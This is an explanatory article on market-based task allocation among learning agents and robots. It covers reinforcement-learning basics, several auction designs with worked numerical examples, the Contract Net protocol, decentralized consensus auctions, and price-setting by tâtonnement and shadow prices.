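# Market-based task allocation among reinforcement-learning agents

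## What it means for learning agents to share out work through a market

Market-based task allocation divides work among agents (programs or robots that choose their own actions) by having them bid for tasks, trade them or respond to prices. Computer scientists had a working protocol of this kind by 1980. Roboticists adopted the idea in the following decades, and *Market-Based Multirobot Coordination* (Dias, Zlot and colleagues, 2005) lists uses ranging from mapping and exploration to robot soccer. More recently, researchers have tried having language models, the text-generating systems behind chatbots, bid for parts of a larger job.

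Learning by trial and reward complicates market allocation because agents start with wrong estimates of what a task is worth and may learn bidding habits that nobody intended. A price formed from such bids helps the group only to the extent that it tracks what the group gains. Whether it does depends a good deal on who owns the agents and what they are buying.

### Reinforcement learning in brief

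Reinforcement learning is the branch of machine learning in which an agent tries actions and adjusts its behaviour according to a numerical reward. For a warehouse robot, the state is everything relevant about its situation at one moment, including its location, load and remaining charge. Its actions are the moves open to it. After each action, the robot enters a new state and receives a reward, say −1 for the energy each move uses and +10 for a delivery. Its policy is the rule by which it picks an action in each state. Learning means improving the policy to increase total reward over the long run.

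Later rewards usually count for less, because a discount factor between 0 and 1 shrinks them for every step of delay. Suppose the discount factor is 0.9 and the robot needs two moves before it makes its delivery. The first move is worth −1 − 0.9 + 0.81 × 10 = 6.2. This is the move's Q-value, the total discounted reward the robot can expect if it takes that action now and the best actions afterwards.

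The robot does not know its Q-values at the start and has to estimate them. Amato (2024), in *An Initial Introduction to Cooperative Multi-Agent Reinforcement Learning*, gives the standard correction, which the robot applies after every step:

Q(s, a) ← Q(s, a) + α [r + γ max Q(s′, a′) − Q(s, a)]

Here s and a are the state and the action, r is the reward received, γ is the discount factor, s′ is the new state, and α sets how far to move the old estimate. Suppose the robot values its first move at 5, receives a reward of −1 for making it, and values the best action from the new state at 8. With γ at 0.9, the new target for the estimate is −1 + 0.9 × 8 = 6.2. With α at 0.1, the estimate rises from 5 to 5.12. The robot can make this correction before any delivery has happened, because it uses its estimate for the next state in place of the rewards that will follow.

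### The words of the market

An agent's valuation of a task is the reward it expects from winning the task minus the cost it expects to incur. A robot that expects a reward of 10 for a delivery and an energy cost of 3 has a valuation of 7. An agent's bid is the amount it offers, which may differ from its valuation. The price is what the winner pays, and the winner's profit is its valuation minus the price. In some markets, a buyer needs work done and agents demand payment for doing it. The payment an agent demands is its ask, and the lowest suitable ask wins.

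Welfare is the total value the group obtains from an allocation. Payments between members cancel out in this total because one agent's expense is another's income. Prices therefore affect welfare only by influencing who does which task, and every agent can make a profit even when the allocation yields much less welfare than the group could have obtained.

### The allocation problem

Three agents, A, B and C, are to take one task each. Their valuations are as follows.

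| Agent | Task 1 | Task 2 | Task 3 |
|---|---|---|---|
| A | 10 | 9 | 3 |
| B | 9 | 6 | 2 |
| C | 4 | 3 | 1 |

The obvious procedure takes the tasks in turn and gives each to the highest bidder still free. With honest bids, A gets task 1 (10), B gets task 2 (6) and C gets task 3 (1), for a welfare of 17. The best division gives task 1 to B and task 2 to A, for a welfare of 9 + 9 + 1 = 19. It is better even though A values task 1 most, because moving A to task 2 lowers welfare by 1 while moving B to task 1 raises it by 3. An auction can find this division if its prices reflect the competition for all the tasks together.

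A central assigner would collect the nine numbers and pick the best of the six possible divisions. Ten agents and ten tasks have 3,628,800 possible divisions, but standard algorithms find the best one without listing them all, so computation is seldom the main difficulty. It is harder to get accurate, current numbers to the assigner. *Adaptive Obstacle-Aware Task Assignment and Planning for Heterogeneous Robot Teaming* (2025) lists reliable communication as a requirement of central methods, and robots in the field often lack it. In *A formal analysis and taxonomy of task allocation in multi-robot systems*, Gerkey and Matarić (2004) complained that after more than a decade of experiments, most work on the problem was still ad hoc, with little theory behind it.

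A second approach is to use reinforcement learning to train one joint policy that chooses every agent's action at once. In principle this can outperform agents that choose separately, because each action can depend on what all of them observe. But ten robots with five actions each have 9,765,625 joint actions, and as Amato explains, the number grows exponentially with the size of the team. The most common compromise is to use shared information during training and then have each agent act only on what it observes itself. *Adaptive Obstacle-Aware Task Assignment* reports that when learned policies allocate tasks, they often struggle to guarantee that two robots will not take the same job, and sometimes succeed less often than auctions do.

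In a market, each agent works out only its own row of the table and sends bids. Dias and Stentz (2003), in *A comparative study between centralized, market-based, and behavioral multirobot coordination approaches*, simulated robot teams of several sizes. They found that the market's costs compared well with a central planner's optimal solutions, and that its computing time compared well with that of robots following simple behavioural rules. This is encouraging, but the robots belonged to one team, so the result is weak evidence about bidders with interests of their own.

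### Hayek's argument and what it takes for granted

The economist Friedrich Hayek made the classic case for markets among people in *The Use of Knowledge in Society* (1945), an essay against central planning. He argued that much of the knowledge an economy depends on never exists in one place. A shipper knows which steamers are sailing half empty this week, and a plant manager knows which machine is idle. Such knowledge goes stale quickly, and turning it into statistics for a planning board removes the details that matter.

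Prices get around this problem. In Hayek's example, tin becomes scarce because a source of supply has gone or somebody has found a new use for it. The people who use tin do not need to know which. The price rises, each of them uses less as far as their own circumstances allow, and the adjustment spreads to tin's substitutes and then to the substitutes for those. Hayek thought that even a planner with complete information would need a number like this for each scarce resource, to avoid solving the whole problem again after every small change. He conceded that the adjustments are probably never perfect, but he thought it marvel enough that people moved in the right direction.

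Hayek's argument for markets assumes that buyers and sellers know their own circumstances better than a planner could, and that they gain by acting on what they know. He could more or less take the first condition for granted, since he had in mind people who had spent years learning a trade. A learning agent may not meet it, because its valuation of a task is an estimate, which can be poor early in training.

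Fradkin and Krishnan (2026) make the dependence exact in *MarketBench* with a small model of two AI agents, one cheap and the other better but more expensive. In an illustrative case, a finished task is worth 10 to the buyer. The cheap agent costs 1 per attempt and succeeds 50% of the time, while the better one costs 4 and succeeds 80% of the time, independently of the first. Always using the cheap agent earns the buyer an average of 10 × 0.5 − 1 = 4 per task. Always using the better one also earns 4, as does running both at once, which succeeds 90% of the time and costs 5.

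Now suppose each agent knows, before it names its ask, whether it can do the particular task. The buyer pays only for success, so an agent that cannot do the task stays out. The cheap agent takes the half of tasks it can do, the better agent takes the 40% that only it can do, and nobody spends anything on the rest. The average rises to 0.5 × 9 + 0.4 × 6 = 6.9. The whole gain comes from what the agents know about themselves, so it disappears if their asks reflect only average success rates that the buyer already has. The assumption that each agent asks for exactly its cost is also optimistic.

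Agents that share out work through a market may have no private knowledge for the market to use. Brynjolfsson and Hitzig (2025), in *AI's Use of Knowledge in Society*, doubt that Hayek's premise of dispersed knowledge will last even for human economies. They argue that AI turns local know-how into data that a head office can copy, and gives the head office the capacity to process it. A retailer's sales records, for example, may now be a better guide to local tastes than the shopkeeper. A team of software agents under one owner looks like an extreme case, since the owner can inspect and copy all of them. Fradkin and Krishnan reply that even a fully public model behaves in ways too intricate and task-specific for anyone to predict its success in advance. They add that an agent also has tools, data and an operator, and a central market maker may see none of these. The second reply seems stronger,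 because the first shows that the centre is ignorant but the agent may be just as ignorant about itself.

### The Contract Net

Smith (1980), in *The Contract Net Protocol*, turned bidding into a general procedure for computers. An earlier network had used bids that measured only how much spare memory a machine had. In Smith's protocol, any machine on the network can describe a task to the others. It then becomes the manager for that task, and the machine that takes on the work becomes the contractor. These roles last only as long as the task, and a machine can be a manager for some tasks and a contractor for others.

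The manager first announces the task with a short description, the conditions a bidder must meet, the information a bid should contain, and a deadline. Each idle machine that qualifies ranks the announcements it has received and may bid on the one that suits it best. The manager ranks the bids and awards the task, which it can do before the deadline if it already has a satisfactory bid. The winning bidder, called the contractor, does the work and reports back. It can also split the task and announce the parts itself, becoming a manager to others. If a contractor fails, its manager can announce the task again.

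Smith's worked example is a simulated network of sensors that maps vehicle traffic. The managers have computing power but no sensors, and the sensor machines have little computing power. A sensor machine waits until just before the deadline of the nearest manager it has heard from, then bids by sending its position and a list of its instruments. The manager picks a group of bidders that covers its area with a suitable mix of instruments. The protocol lets each side use its own criteria to choose the other.

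A Contract Net bid describes a machine's abilities, and no money changes hands. Smith had reason to be wary of single numbers, because using numerical priorities means assuming that all the machines agree on what matters and that importance fits on one scale. Any market with prices makes the second assumption. Reinforcement learning makes it too, because a reward is one number, which is partly why prices suit learning agents so naturally. The protocol also relied on the machines to judge their own eligibility, and there was little reason not to, since they were cooperating. The 2025 survey *Task Allocation for Autonomous Machines using Computational Intelligence and Deep Reinforcement Learning* still presents the market in much the same way, as four phases that end with a manager choosing a team from the applicants' résumés.

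### A batch of tasks, or the next move

In the three-agent example, the market sells tasks from a batch, and the difficulty is that the tasks compete for the same agents. A market can also sell the right to act next in a job with many steps. Gemp, Trivedi and colleagues (2026), in *Decentralized LLM Workflows via Sequential Auctions*, explain this with a grid on which a piece has to reach a goal. An "Up" agent and a "Down" agent bid at every square, and the winner moves the piece, whereas a single controller would choose every move itself. With language models, the piece is a document or a half-solved problem, and each winner adds its own work to it.

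Most steps in such a job earn nothing immediately. Gathering evidence for an answer costs money, and the reward arrives only with the finished answer. An early agent's valuation must therefore include the later rewards its work makes possible, as a Q-value does. In *Decentralized Reinforcement Learning*, Chang, Kaushik and colleagues (2020) prove that the group follows the best possible policy if every agent bids its optimal Q-value in every state and the highest bidder acts. On its own, this result nearly restates the definition of the best policy. The hard part is giving each agent a reason to bid its optimal Q-value, which Chang and colleagues do by having each winner collect payment from the next winner. They liken the usual method, a single policy trained on a single objective, to a command economy.

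### One owner or many

Some markets exist only inside one team. Dias and Stentz (2003), in *TraderBots*, describe robots that each try to maximise their own profit, but the designers chose the revenues and costs so that pursuing profit would move the team towards the best overall plan. The agents in *Learning Self-Orchestration in Decentralized Agent Swarms* (2026) train together on tasks with a verified reward. The highest bidder takes the turn, and its bid determines how much of the resulting value goes back to the agent that acted before it. An agent in such a market gains nothing for its owner by misreporting a valuation, since another of the owner's agents loses any money it saves.

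When agents have separate owners, however, the profit is real money to those owners. Tomašev, Franklin and colleagues (2025), in *Virtual Agent Economies*, imagine two personal assistants bidding for the same holiday accommodation on behalf of different people, and a robot that pays a stranger's robot to do a job nearby. As Gemp and colleagues point out, an owner who expects no profit has little reason to enter the market.

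That gives these agents a reason to misreport their valuations. Suppose that only task 1 is for sale, in a first-price auction, where the highest bidder wins and pays its own bid. A values the task at 10 and B at 9. If B bids 9, A wins with a bid of 10 but makes no profit, while a bid of 9.50 wins and makes 0.50. Bidding below one's valuation to keep a profit is called bid shading. If A bids 8, B wins and welfare falls from 10 to 9. In a one-off sale, a second-price auction, where the highest bidder pays the second-highest bid, removes this incentive because A pays 9 whether it bids 9.50 or 10. Economists call an auction truthful when bidding one's real valuation is the best choice whatever the others do.

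Agents with a single owner can also learn to shade their bids below their valuations if each is trained to maximise its own profit. The owner can change that objective or set every bid equal to the agent's valuation, but cannot do either to a competitor's agent.

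## Auctioning a batch of tasks

The simplest market sells one task, once. Even there, the payment rule determines how much a bidder has to know about its rivals.

### One task for sale

A first-price auction is easy to run and works well in a team whose robots all bid their true valuations. Competing agents, however, will bid below their valuations, and how far below they should bid depends on the others' bids, which they don't know in advance. While one agent learns to predict those bids, the other agents are changing them.

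In a second-price auction, an agent does not need to estimate the other bids. This format is also called a Vickrey auction, after William Vickrey, who analysed it in 1961. Let v be an agent's valuation and h the highest bid from anybody else. If the agent wins, it pays h whatever its own bid was, so its bid affects only whether it wins. Winning is worth v − h and losing is worth nothing, so the agent wants to win when h is below v and lose when h is above v. A bid of v produces the preferred outcome in both cases, and when h equals v the outcome makes no difference to the agent. Bidding v therefore does at least as well as any other bid for every possible h. The same reasoning applies in reverse when agents name asks and the winner receives the second-lowest one.

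The agent still has to know v. A robot that believes a delivery is worth 12 when it is worth 8 will bid 12, beat a rival's bid of 10, pay 10 and lose 2. A truthful auction gives agents a reason to report their estimates honestly, but it does not make the estimates accurate.

### One task after another

The easiest way to extend a single-task auction to several tasks is to sell them one at a time. The three agents from the earlier table, who can do one task each, value tasks 1, 2 and 3 at 10, 9 and 3 (A), 9, 6 and 2 (B), and 4, 3 and 1 (C). Suppose the auctioneer sells the tasks in order by second-price auction, and every agent still free bids its valuation. A wins task 1 and pays 9, B wins task 2 and pays 3, and C wins task 3 and pays nothing. Welfare is 17, although 19 was possible, and A earns only 1. If A had stayed out of the first sale, it would have won task 2 for 3 and earned 6. Bidding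 its valuation, which is an agent's best choice in a single second-price auction, may therefore not be its best choice when other sales follow.

A's best bid for task 1 is its valuation minus what it could earn by waiting. Suppose every agent can work out its best bids this way, starting from the last sale. The last free agent gets task 3 for nothing, so waiting for it is worth 3 to A, 2 to B and 1 to C. In the second sale, A would therefore bid 9 − 3 = 6, B would bid 6 − 2 = 4, and C would bid 3 − 1 = 2. If C is one of the two bidders left, it loses and the winner pays 2, so waiting for task 2 is worth 9 − 2 = 7 to A and 6 − 2 = 4 to B. In the first sale, A bids 10 − 7 = 3, B bids 9 − 4 = 5 and C bids 4 − 1 = 3. B wins task 1 for 3, A wins task 2 for 2, C takes task 3 for nothing, and welfare is 19.

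The sequence now works, but only because the agents know one another's valuations, which a market is supposed to make unnecessary. An agent that learns by reward might reach similar conclusions from experience, since the value of waiting is an expected future reward.

The auctioneer can also improve the division of tasks by choosing the order of sale. In *Agent Coordination with Regret Clearing* (Koenig, Zheng and colleagues, 2008), the auctioneer first sells the task with the largest regret, the gap between its best and second-best bids. In the example, the regret is 3 for task 2 and 1 for each of the others, so task 2 goes first, to A. Task 1 then goes to B and task 3 to C, and plain honest bids produce the best division. The rule is a heuristic and may not always find the best division. In the paper's experiments, it lowered the team's costs in three of the four settings.

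Each robot on a team can usually take several tasks, and it bids the extra cost of adding a task to those it already has. Dias and colleagues cite a proof that when robots bid this way in a sequence of single-task auctions, the sum of their costs is at most twice the lowest possible. If the team instead wants to minimise the largest cost that any one robot bears, the bound gets looser as the team grows. Both objectives are common, and *Task Allocation using a Team of Robots* (Aziz, Pal and colleagues, 2022) lists several others, including total reward and the number of tasks completed. Even accurate bids can lead to a poor allocation if they measure something other than the team's objective.

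### All the tasks at once

Selling the tasks in parallel saves time, but A is the highest bidder for all three tasks and can do only one. The auction needs a way to make A choose one and to let the other agents know which tasks are left.

Dimitri Bertsekas proposed an auction algorithm for assigning a batch of tasks in 1979. Each task has a price, and an agent's margin on a task is the agent's valuation of the task minus its current price. At each step, an agent without a task takes the one with its best margin, even if another agent holds it. The agent then raises that task's price by the gap between its best and second-best margins, plus a small step ε. The gap is the most the agent can add to the price without preferring another task, and ε takes the price slightly past that point.

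With ε at 0.25, all prices at zero and A bidding first, the three agents need four bids:

| Bidder | Its margins on tasks 1, 2, 3 | Bids on | Price rises by | New price |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | 10, 9, 3 | Task 1 | 1 + 0.25 | 1.25 |
| B | 7.75, 6, 2 | Task 1, displacing A | 1.75 + 0.25 | 3.25 |
| A | 6.75, 9, 3 | Task 2 | 2.25 + 0.25 | 2.50 |
| C | 0.75, 0.50, 1 | Task 3 | 0.25 + 0.25 | 0.50 |

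The auction produces the best division, with B on task 1, A on task 2 and C on task 3. A gave up task 1 because B's bid made it expensive and A, unlike B, had a good alternative.

The auction always ends. Once a task receives a bid, some agent holds it from then on, so the auction stops when the last task receives its first bid. Every bid raises a price by at least ε, so if agents keep bidding on the popular tasks, a task without bids eventually offers one of them a better margin, and that agent bids on it.

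The final division is also nearly optimal. When an agent takes a task, its margin there is within ε of its best margin anywhere, and this remains true while it holds the task because the other prices never fall. Let W be the welfare of the final division, W* the best possible welfare, P the sum of all the prices and n the number of agents, with as many tasks as agents. Compare what each agent earns in the final division with what it would earn, at the same prices, in the best one. It can be worse off by at most ε, so adding up over all the agents gives

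W − P ≥ W* − P − nε, and therefore W ≥ W* − nε.

If all the valuations are whole numbers, W and W* are too, and so is the shortfall. With ε below 1/n, the shortfall is less than 1, so it must be zero. In the example, ε has to be below one third.

If the step ε is zero, the auction can run forever. *New Auction Algorithms for the Assignment Problem and Extensions* (Bertsekas, 2023) gives an example with three agents and three tasks, where two tasks are equally valuable to every agent and the third is worthless. With ε at zero, the agent left without a good task values the two equally, so it takes one without raising its price. The agent it displaced then does the same, and the cycle never ends. A positive ε breaks the cycle but can start a price war. If the good tasks are worth 1,000 each and ε is 0.25, the agents make roughly 4,000 small bids before one of them bids on the worthless task.

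The usual remedy is to run the auction with a large ε first, then repeat it with smaller and smaller values, each time starting from the prices the last run reached. Good starting prices help in general, so a team whose tasks change only slightly from one moment to the next can reuse its old prices. Bertsekas writes in *Auction Algorithms* that the method remains valid even when agents bid at arbitrary times, using prices that are outdated because of communication delays.

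All of this assumes that agents follow the bidding rule. Bertsekas designed the algorithm to compute a good division, and the prices are a means to that end. They depend on who bids first. If C opens the bidding in the example, the agents reach the same division after six bids, with prices of 3.75, 3.00 and 1.00. An auctioneer that wants honest valuations from rivals needs a more principled way to set payments.

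### What each winner should pay

The Vickrey-Clarke-Groves mechanism, which Edward Clarke and Theodore Groves developed in the early 1970s, extends the second-price auction to many tasks. Every agent reports its valuations of all the tasks, and the auctioneer picks the allocation with the highest total reported value. Each winner then pays the loss in value that its presence causes the other agents. With a single task, that loss is the second-highest bid, because the runner-up would otherwise have won the task.

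For the three agents, the payments are:

| Winner | Others' best welfare without it | Others' welfare with it | Payment |
|---|---|---|---|
| A, on task 2 | 9 + 3 = 12 | 9 + 1 = 10 | 2 |
| B, on task 1 | 10 + 3 = 13 | 9 + 1 = 10 | 3 |
| C, on task 3 | 9 + 9 = 18 | 9 + 9 = 18 | 0 |

Reporting honestly is again an agent's best choice, whatever the others report. Its profit is its valuation of the task it gets, plus the others' welfare in the chosen division, minus the welfare the others would have had if the agent were absent. Its report cannot affect the last amount. The first two add up to the whole group's welfare, counted at the agent's real valuations and the others' reported ones. The agent therefore wants the division that maximises this sum, and the auctioneer picks that division if the agent reports honestly.

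The same three payments can also be calculated as supporting prices, at which no agent prefers another task to the one it gets in the best division. In the example, C gets task 3. Its margin there is 1 minus the price of task 3, and its margin on task 1 is 4 minus the price of task 1, so task 1 must cost at least 3 more than task 3. Similarly, task 2 must cost at least 2 more than task 3. No price can be negative, so the lowest candidates are 3, 2 and 0. At these prices, A's margins are 7, 7 and 3, B's are 6, 4 and 2, and C's are 1, 1 and 1. No agent prefers another task to its own, so these are the lowest supporting prices, and they equal the payments in the table. A and C are indifferent between some of the tasks, so someone still has to tell them which to take.

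*Unit-Demand Bidders and Walrasian Equilibria* (Roughgarden, 2014) proves that when each agent wants only one task, the Vickrey-Clarke-Groves payments are the lowest prices that support the best division. In its simplest example, four bidders value one item at 10, 8, 4 and 3. Any price from 8 to 10 supports giving the item to the highest bidder, and the second-price auction charges 8.

*Note on VCG vs. Price Raising for Matching Markets* (Kern, Manthey and Uetz, 2016) shows that an auctioneer can ask bidders for their valuations, charge the lowest supporting prices and leave no bidder with a reason to lie. With higher supporting prices, bidders may have a reason to lie, even though those prices lead to the same division when everyone is honest. The note corrects an impression, spread by a popular textbook and lecture notes based on it, that an auctioneer could compute the lowest supporting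 prices only if it already knew the real valuations.

Roughgarden also proves that the payment for a task equals the welfare the group would gain from a second copy of it. With two copies of task 1, A and B could do one each and C could move up to task 2, for a welfare of 10 + 9 + 3 = 22. This is 3 more than with one copy, which matches task 1's price of 3. A second copy of task 3 would add nothing, so task 3 is free. Prices measure the value of another copy in this way when agents bid honestly, know their valuations and want one task each.

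### Bundles

Robots can often take several tasks, and the effort one task requires may depend on the others. Two deliveries in the same street take little more effort than one. If a robot has to bid on each separately, it may win only one, so it cannot be sure of that saving when it bids. A combinatorial auction lets agents bid on bundles of tasks, so the robot can bid what the two deliveries are worth together.

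Bundle auctions are difficult because the number of possible bundles roughly doubles with each extra task, reaching 1,048,575 with 20 tasks. Dias and colleagues point out that choosing the winning bids is NP-hard in general, so every known exact method can take impractically long on large cases. Working out a bid can be just as hard, since pricing a bundle of places to visit means finding a good route through them. Auctioneers therefore offer only some combinations, or bidders group neighbouring tasks and bid on the groups. This makes the auction quick to settle, but the best allocation may include a bundle that nobody bid on.

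These shortcuts also weaken the Vickrey-Clarke-Groves argument for honest reporting, which relies on the auctioneer finding the best division for the reported valuations. If the auctioneer finds only a good division, an agent may gain by misreporting its valuations in a way that leads the auctioneer to a better one.

*Sequential Bundle-Bid Single-Sale Auction Algorithms for Decentralized Control*, by Koenig, Tovey and colleagues, describes a compromise between auctioning tasks one at a time and taking bids on all bundles. Its auctions sell a fixed number of tasks in each round. Each agent then needs to submit only a constant number of bids per round, however many tasks remain, and the time needed to pick the winner is proportional to the number of agents.

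### Teams without an auctioneer

An auctioneer is a single point of failure, and robots spread over a wide area may not be able to reach one. *Consensus-Based Decentralized Auctions for Robust Task Allocation* (Choi, Brunet and How, 2009) removes the auctioneer. In its consensus-based bundle algorithm, each robot keeps its own record of the highest bid it knows of for each task and who made it. The robots repeatedly update their records until no record changes.

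A robot first builds a bundle, one task at a time. It works out how much each remaining task would add to the value of its current plan, ignores any for which it knows of a higher bid, and adds the task with the largest gain. That gain is its bid for the task. It stops when its bundle is full or it knows of a higher bid for every remaining task.

Neighbouring robots then exchange their records. A robot that finds a higher bid for one of its tasks drops that task and every task it added afterwards, because it calculated its bids for the later tasks assuming it would do the earlier one. It then adds tasks again using the updated record.

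Suppose robots R and S can each carry two parcels, and a parcel delivered second earns half its value because it arrives late. If delivered first, parcels X, Y and Z are worth 10, 8 and 5 to R, and 12, 6 and 4 to S. R starts by bidding 10 on X and 4 on Y, and S bids 12 on X and 3 on Y. After they exchange bids, R drops X because S outbid it, and S drops Y because R outbid it. R also drops its winning bid on Y, because it had based that bid on delivering Y second. R then bids 8 on Y and 2.5 on Z, while S bids 2 on Z. S ends up with X, and R with Y and Z, for a total value of 22.5, the highest possible.

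Choi and colleagues prove that the robots end up without conflicting assignments and with at least half the best possible value, provided that the scoring has diminishing returns, meaning that a task never adds more to a long bundle than to a shorter one contained in it. Rewards that shrink with delay, as in the parcel example, meet this condition. Accounting for travel can violate it, because a second delivery adds less travel once the robot is already going to that street. Without the condition, a robot's bid for one task can rise because it has won another, and the bidding may never settle.

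The one-half figure is easiest to see when each robot can take only one task. The algorithm then ends with the same division as a greedy procedure that always matches the robot and task with the highest remaining value. If the greedy procedure missed a match in the best division, an earlier greedy match worth at least as much must have used up the robot or the task. Each greedy match can block at most two matches in the best division this way, so the best division is worth at most twice the greedy one. The ratio can come close to two. For example, if one robot values two tasks at 10 and 9 and another values them at 9 and 0, the greedy procedure gets 10 where 18 was possible.

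Under the consensus algorithm, agents A, B and C would end up with the greedy division, worth 17, because A bids its whole value of 10 for task 1 and keeps it. This bid is simpler than the one in Bertsekas's auction, but it doesn't show B and C that A has a good alternative, which lowers welfare by 2 units. In Bertsekas's auction, A would bid only its margin over its next-best task, which takes that alternative into account.

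In return, the team needs much less from its network. Robots that disagree about the state of the world still divide the tasks without conflicts, because they only have to agree on the bids. According to *Consensus-based auctions for decentralized task assignment*, the MIT thesis behind the algorithm, how long they take to agree depends on the layout of the network. In the thesis's simulations, the bundle version did much better than repeated runs of the one-task version and converged faster.

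*Greedy Decentralized Auction-based Task Allocation for Multi-Agent Systems* (Braquet and Bakolas, 2021) adapts the scheme to tasks that several robots may attempt together. Each robot bids its marginal contribution, which is the team's total value with the robot on the task minus the total without it. If a task is worth 10 and each robot has an independent 50% chance of completing it, the first robot contributes 5 and the second 2.5, before any deduction for travel. The bidding converges in at most as many rounds as there are robots. Braquet and Bakolas note that running without a central coordinator adds significant computing time, so a team with reliable communications may be better off with an auctioneer.

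### What the surveys of robot teams found

Auctions have been tested in practice longest in robot teams, almost always with bids calculated by formulas that engineers wrote. In their 2005 survey, Dias and colleagues found that auctions worked best between two extremes. When one computer could plan for the whole team, a market was often more complicated to build and produced worse plans. When simple reactive behaviour was enough, a market added communication and computing for little benefit.

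Solution quality depended heavily on what the robots could trade after the first allocation. Robots that swap only single tasks can get stuck when improving the allocation requires a larger exchange. Dias and colleagues cite a proof that, with a sufficiently rich set of contracts, such trading reaches the best overall allocation in a finite number of steps, though this may take a long time. They also report that awarding more tasks per auction saved time but could make the allocation worse.

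Communication was rarely the obstacle with single tasks. *Progress on Agent Coordination with Cooperative Auctions* attributes this to agents sending only essential summary information and computing their bids in parallel. Computation was more of a problem, because when many robots announced many tasks at about the same time, bidders could spend so long valuing them that they missed deadlines or had no capacity left to do the work. At the time of the survey, researchers had not tried market methods on teams of more than a few robots, so the evidence on scaling came mostly from theory and simulation.

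Auctions were more clearly successful in helping teams recover from failures. A robot that loses part of its equipment can auction the tasks it can no longer do. Robots can also listen for regular signals from their teammates and auction the tasks of any that go silent. Dias and colleagues describe teams that towed broken robots away for repair and let them rejoin afterwards. But they knew of no formal study of how quickly any coordination method responded to such events, and the field had not worked out suitable penalties for a robot that breaks a contract. Tasks that arrive during a mission are less disruptive. *Partial Replanning for Decentralized Dynamic Task Allocation*, by Buckman, How and Choi, extends the consensus algorithm so that the team can assign these new tasks without reallocating all the others.

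The weaknesses that Dias and colleagues stressed most were the shortage of performance guarantees and the lack of any systematic way to design the cost and revenue functions behind the bids. If a robot misjudges what a task will cost it, the error affects the allocation. They thought learning could reduce the need for accurate estimates in advance, and a few groups had tried it in simulated robot soccer and distributed sensing. Dias and colleagues knew of no team of physical robots that combined a market with learning.

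## Setting prices without an auction

In Bertsekas's auction, agents raise prices by bidding. A market can instead use a price-setter that posts a price for each task or scarce resource. Agents respond with what they want at those prices, and the price-setter raises the price where demand exceeds supply and lowers it where demand falls short. Economists call this process tâtonnement, French for "groping", and trace it to the nineteenth-century economist Léon Walras. Each agent only has to choose well at the current prices, without stating a valuation or predicting anyone's bid. A reinforcement learner can do this by treating the price as one more cost.

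### Market-oriented programming

Wellman's *A Market-Oriented Programming Environment and its Application to Distributed Multicommodity Flow Problems* (1993) turned this process into a way of writing programs. The designer specifies the goods, the agents that produce or consume them, and how those agents bid. Wellman's software, WALRAS, then runs the market. For each good, the agents submit a demand curve, which gives the quantity they would want at each possible price if all other prices stayed the same. The software finds the price at which demand equals supply and posts it, and any agent whose plans depended on the old price revises its bids. The market is in a competitive equilibrium when every agent has its best choice at the current prices and supply equals demand for every good.

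In Wellman's example, two shippers use a small transport network. One must move 10 units of cargo from location 1 to location 4, and the other must move 10 units from 4 to 1. Each can send part of its load on a detour, and the two detours share a link. The cost per unit on every link rises with traffic. When the shippers split the cost of each link in proportion to their use, each sends 2.86 units over the shared link and the total cost is 1,143. The cheapest plan costs 1,136 and puts about a quarter less traffic on the shared link.

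The shippers overuse the link because they pay its average cost. At their level of traffic, a unit on the shared link costs about 16 on average, but one more unit raises the total by about 28, and the other shipper bears part of the difference. Wellman therefore added an agent for each link that sells transport on it for profit. Each seller expands its service until the price equals the cost of one more unit. With these sellers, the market found the cheapest plan, coming within 10% of the right cargo movements after 36 rounds of bidding and within 1% after 72. The saving is below 1%, but the example shows that a price can balance supply and demand without reflecting the cost to the group.

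Prices may also fail to settle. One sufficient condition for convergence is gross substitutability, which holds when a rise in one good's price never reduces demand for the others. An agent that needs a truck and a driver together violates this condition because it hires fewer drivers when trucks become expensive. Prices also swing when all agents respond at once and overreact to the last imbalance, so WALRAS calls on agents in random order. *Fisher Meets Lindahl* (2025) describes a convergence guarantee for a broad family of preferences if the price steps are small enough. The family excludes agents that switch all their spending to whichever good is the better bargain.

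When the goods are chores, the price is a payment to the agent, and it should rise when too few agents take the chore. Chaudhury, Kroer and colleagues (2026), in *Fully Distributed Tâtonnement for Chores Markets*, study agents that each need to earn a fixed amount and look for the least unpleasant way to do it. With such agents, the obvious rule of adding a multiple of the shortfall to each payment can make prices grow without limit. If one agent needs to earn 10 and the only chore pays 12 in total, the agent does five sixths of it and stops. The undone part raises the payment, and the agent then does even less.

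The remedy is to multiply each payment by 1 + ηy, where y is the part of the chore left undone (negative if agents want to do too much of it) and η is a small step. If the payments initially add up to what the agents need to earn in total, the increases and decreases cancel and the total stays the same. Chaudhury and colleagues prove that these payments converge to an equilibrium. Updating a payment requires only that chore's shortfall, but someone has to set the correct total at the start. Agents that maximise profit don't cause this problem, because they take on more work as pay rises.

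### The price of a shared resource

Agents with separate tasks may still compete for something that all the tasks use, such as charging slots, warehouse space or computing time. Let r be the reward an agent collects at a given step, u the amount of the resource it uses, and G the amount available to everyone. The group wants the largest total reward for which total use stays within G. Now replace the limit with a charge of λ for every unit used, and credit the group with λG for the capacity it has. The objective, added up over all steps, becomes

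Σ r + λ(G − Σ u) = Σ (r − λu) + λG

where the sums run over the agents. With λ fixed, λG is a constant, and every other term belongs to a single agent. Each agent can therefore solve its own decision problem, with λu subtracted from its reward, and ignore the others. Mathematicians call λ a Lagrange multiplier, and economists call it a shadow price. The price-setter's job is to find the right λ, which it can do by excess demand:

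λ ← max(0, λ + η (total use − G))

Suppose three robots share four charging slots. A first slot is worth 8 to R, 6 to S and 4 to T, and a second is worth a further 3, 1 and 1. With a starting price of 0 and a step η of 1, the market needs two rounds:

| Price | R requests | S requests | T requests | Total | Next price |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 2 | 2 | 2 | 6 | 0 + (6 − 4) = 2 |
| 2 | 2 | 1 | 1 | 4 | 2 |

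Any price between 1 and 3 would allocate the four slots to their four most valuable uses, for a welfare of 21. A fifth slot would add 1 to welfare and losing the fourth would reduce it by 3, so the price lies between the group's gain from one more slot and its loss from one fewer. When capacity varies smoothly, the gain and loss per unit become equal. *CLAUSE* (2025) uses this property in a question-answering system with learned prices on text, waiting time and searches. At the optimum, each price equals the accuracy gained from one more unit of that budget.

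For a real robot, each value in the example comes from a planning problem, because charging now may save a trip later. Re-solving it after every price change would be slow. *Deep reinforcement learning for weakly coupled MDP's with continuous actions* (2024) instead trains a network that takes the price as an input and estimates Q-values for any price. As the price rises, the agent favours actions with more value per unit of the resource. *Dynamic Driver Allocation Under Latent Demand Regimes* (2026) applies the same decomposition to a pool of drivers shared among stores, and varies the price to trace what each store would pay for one more driver.

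### Oscillation and the gap to the optimum

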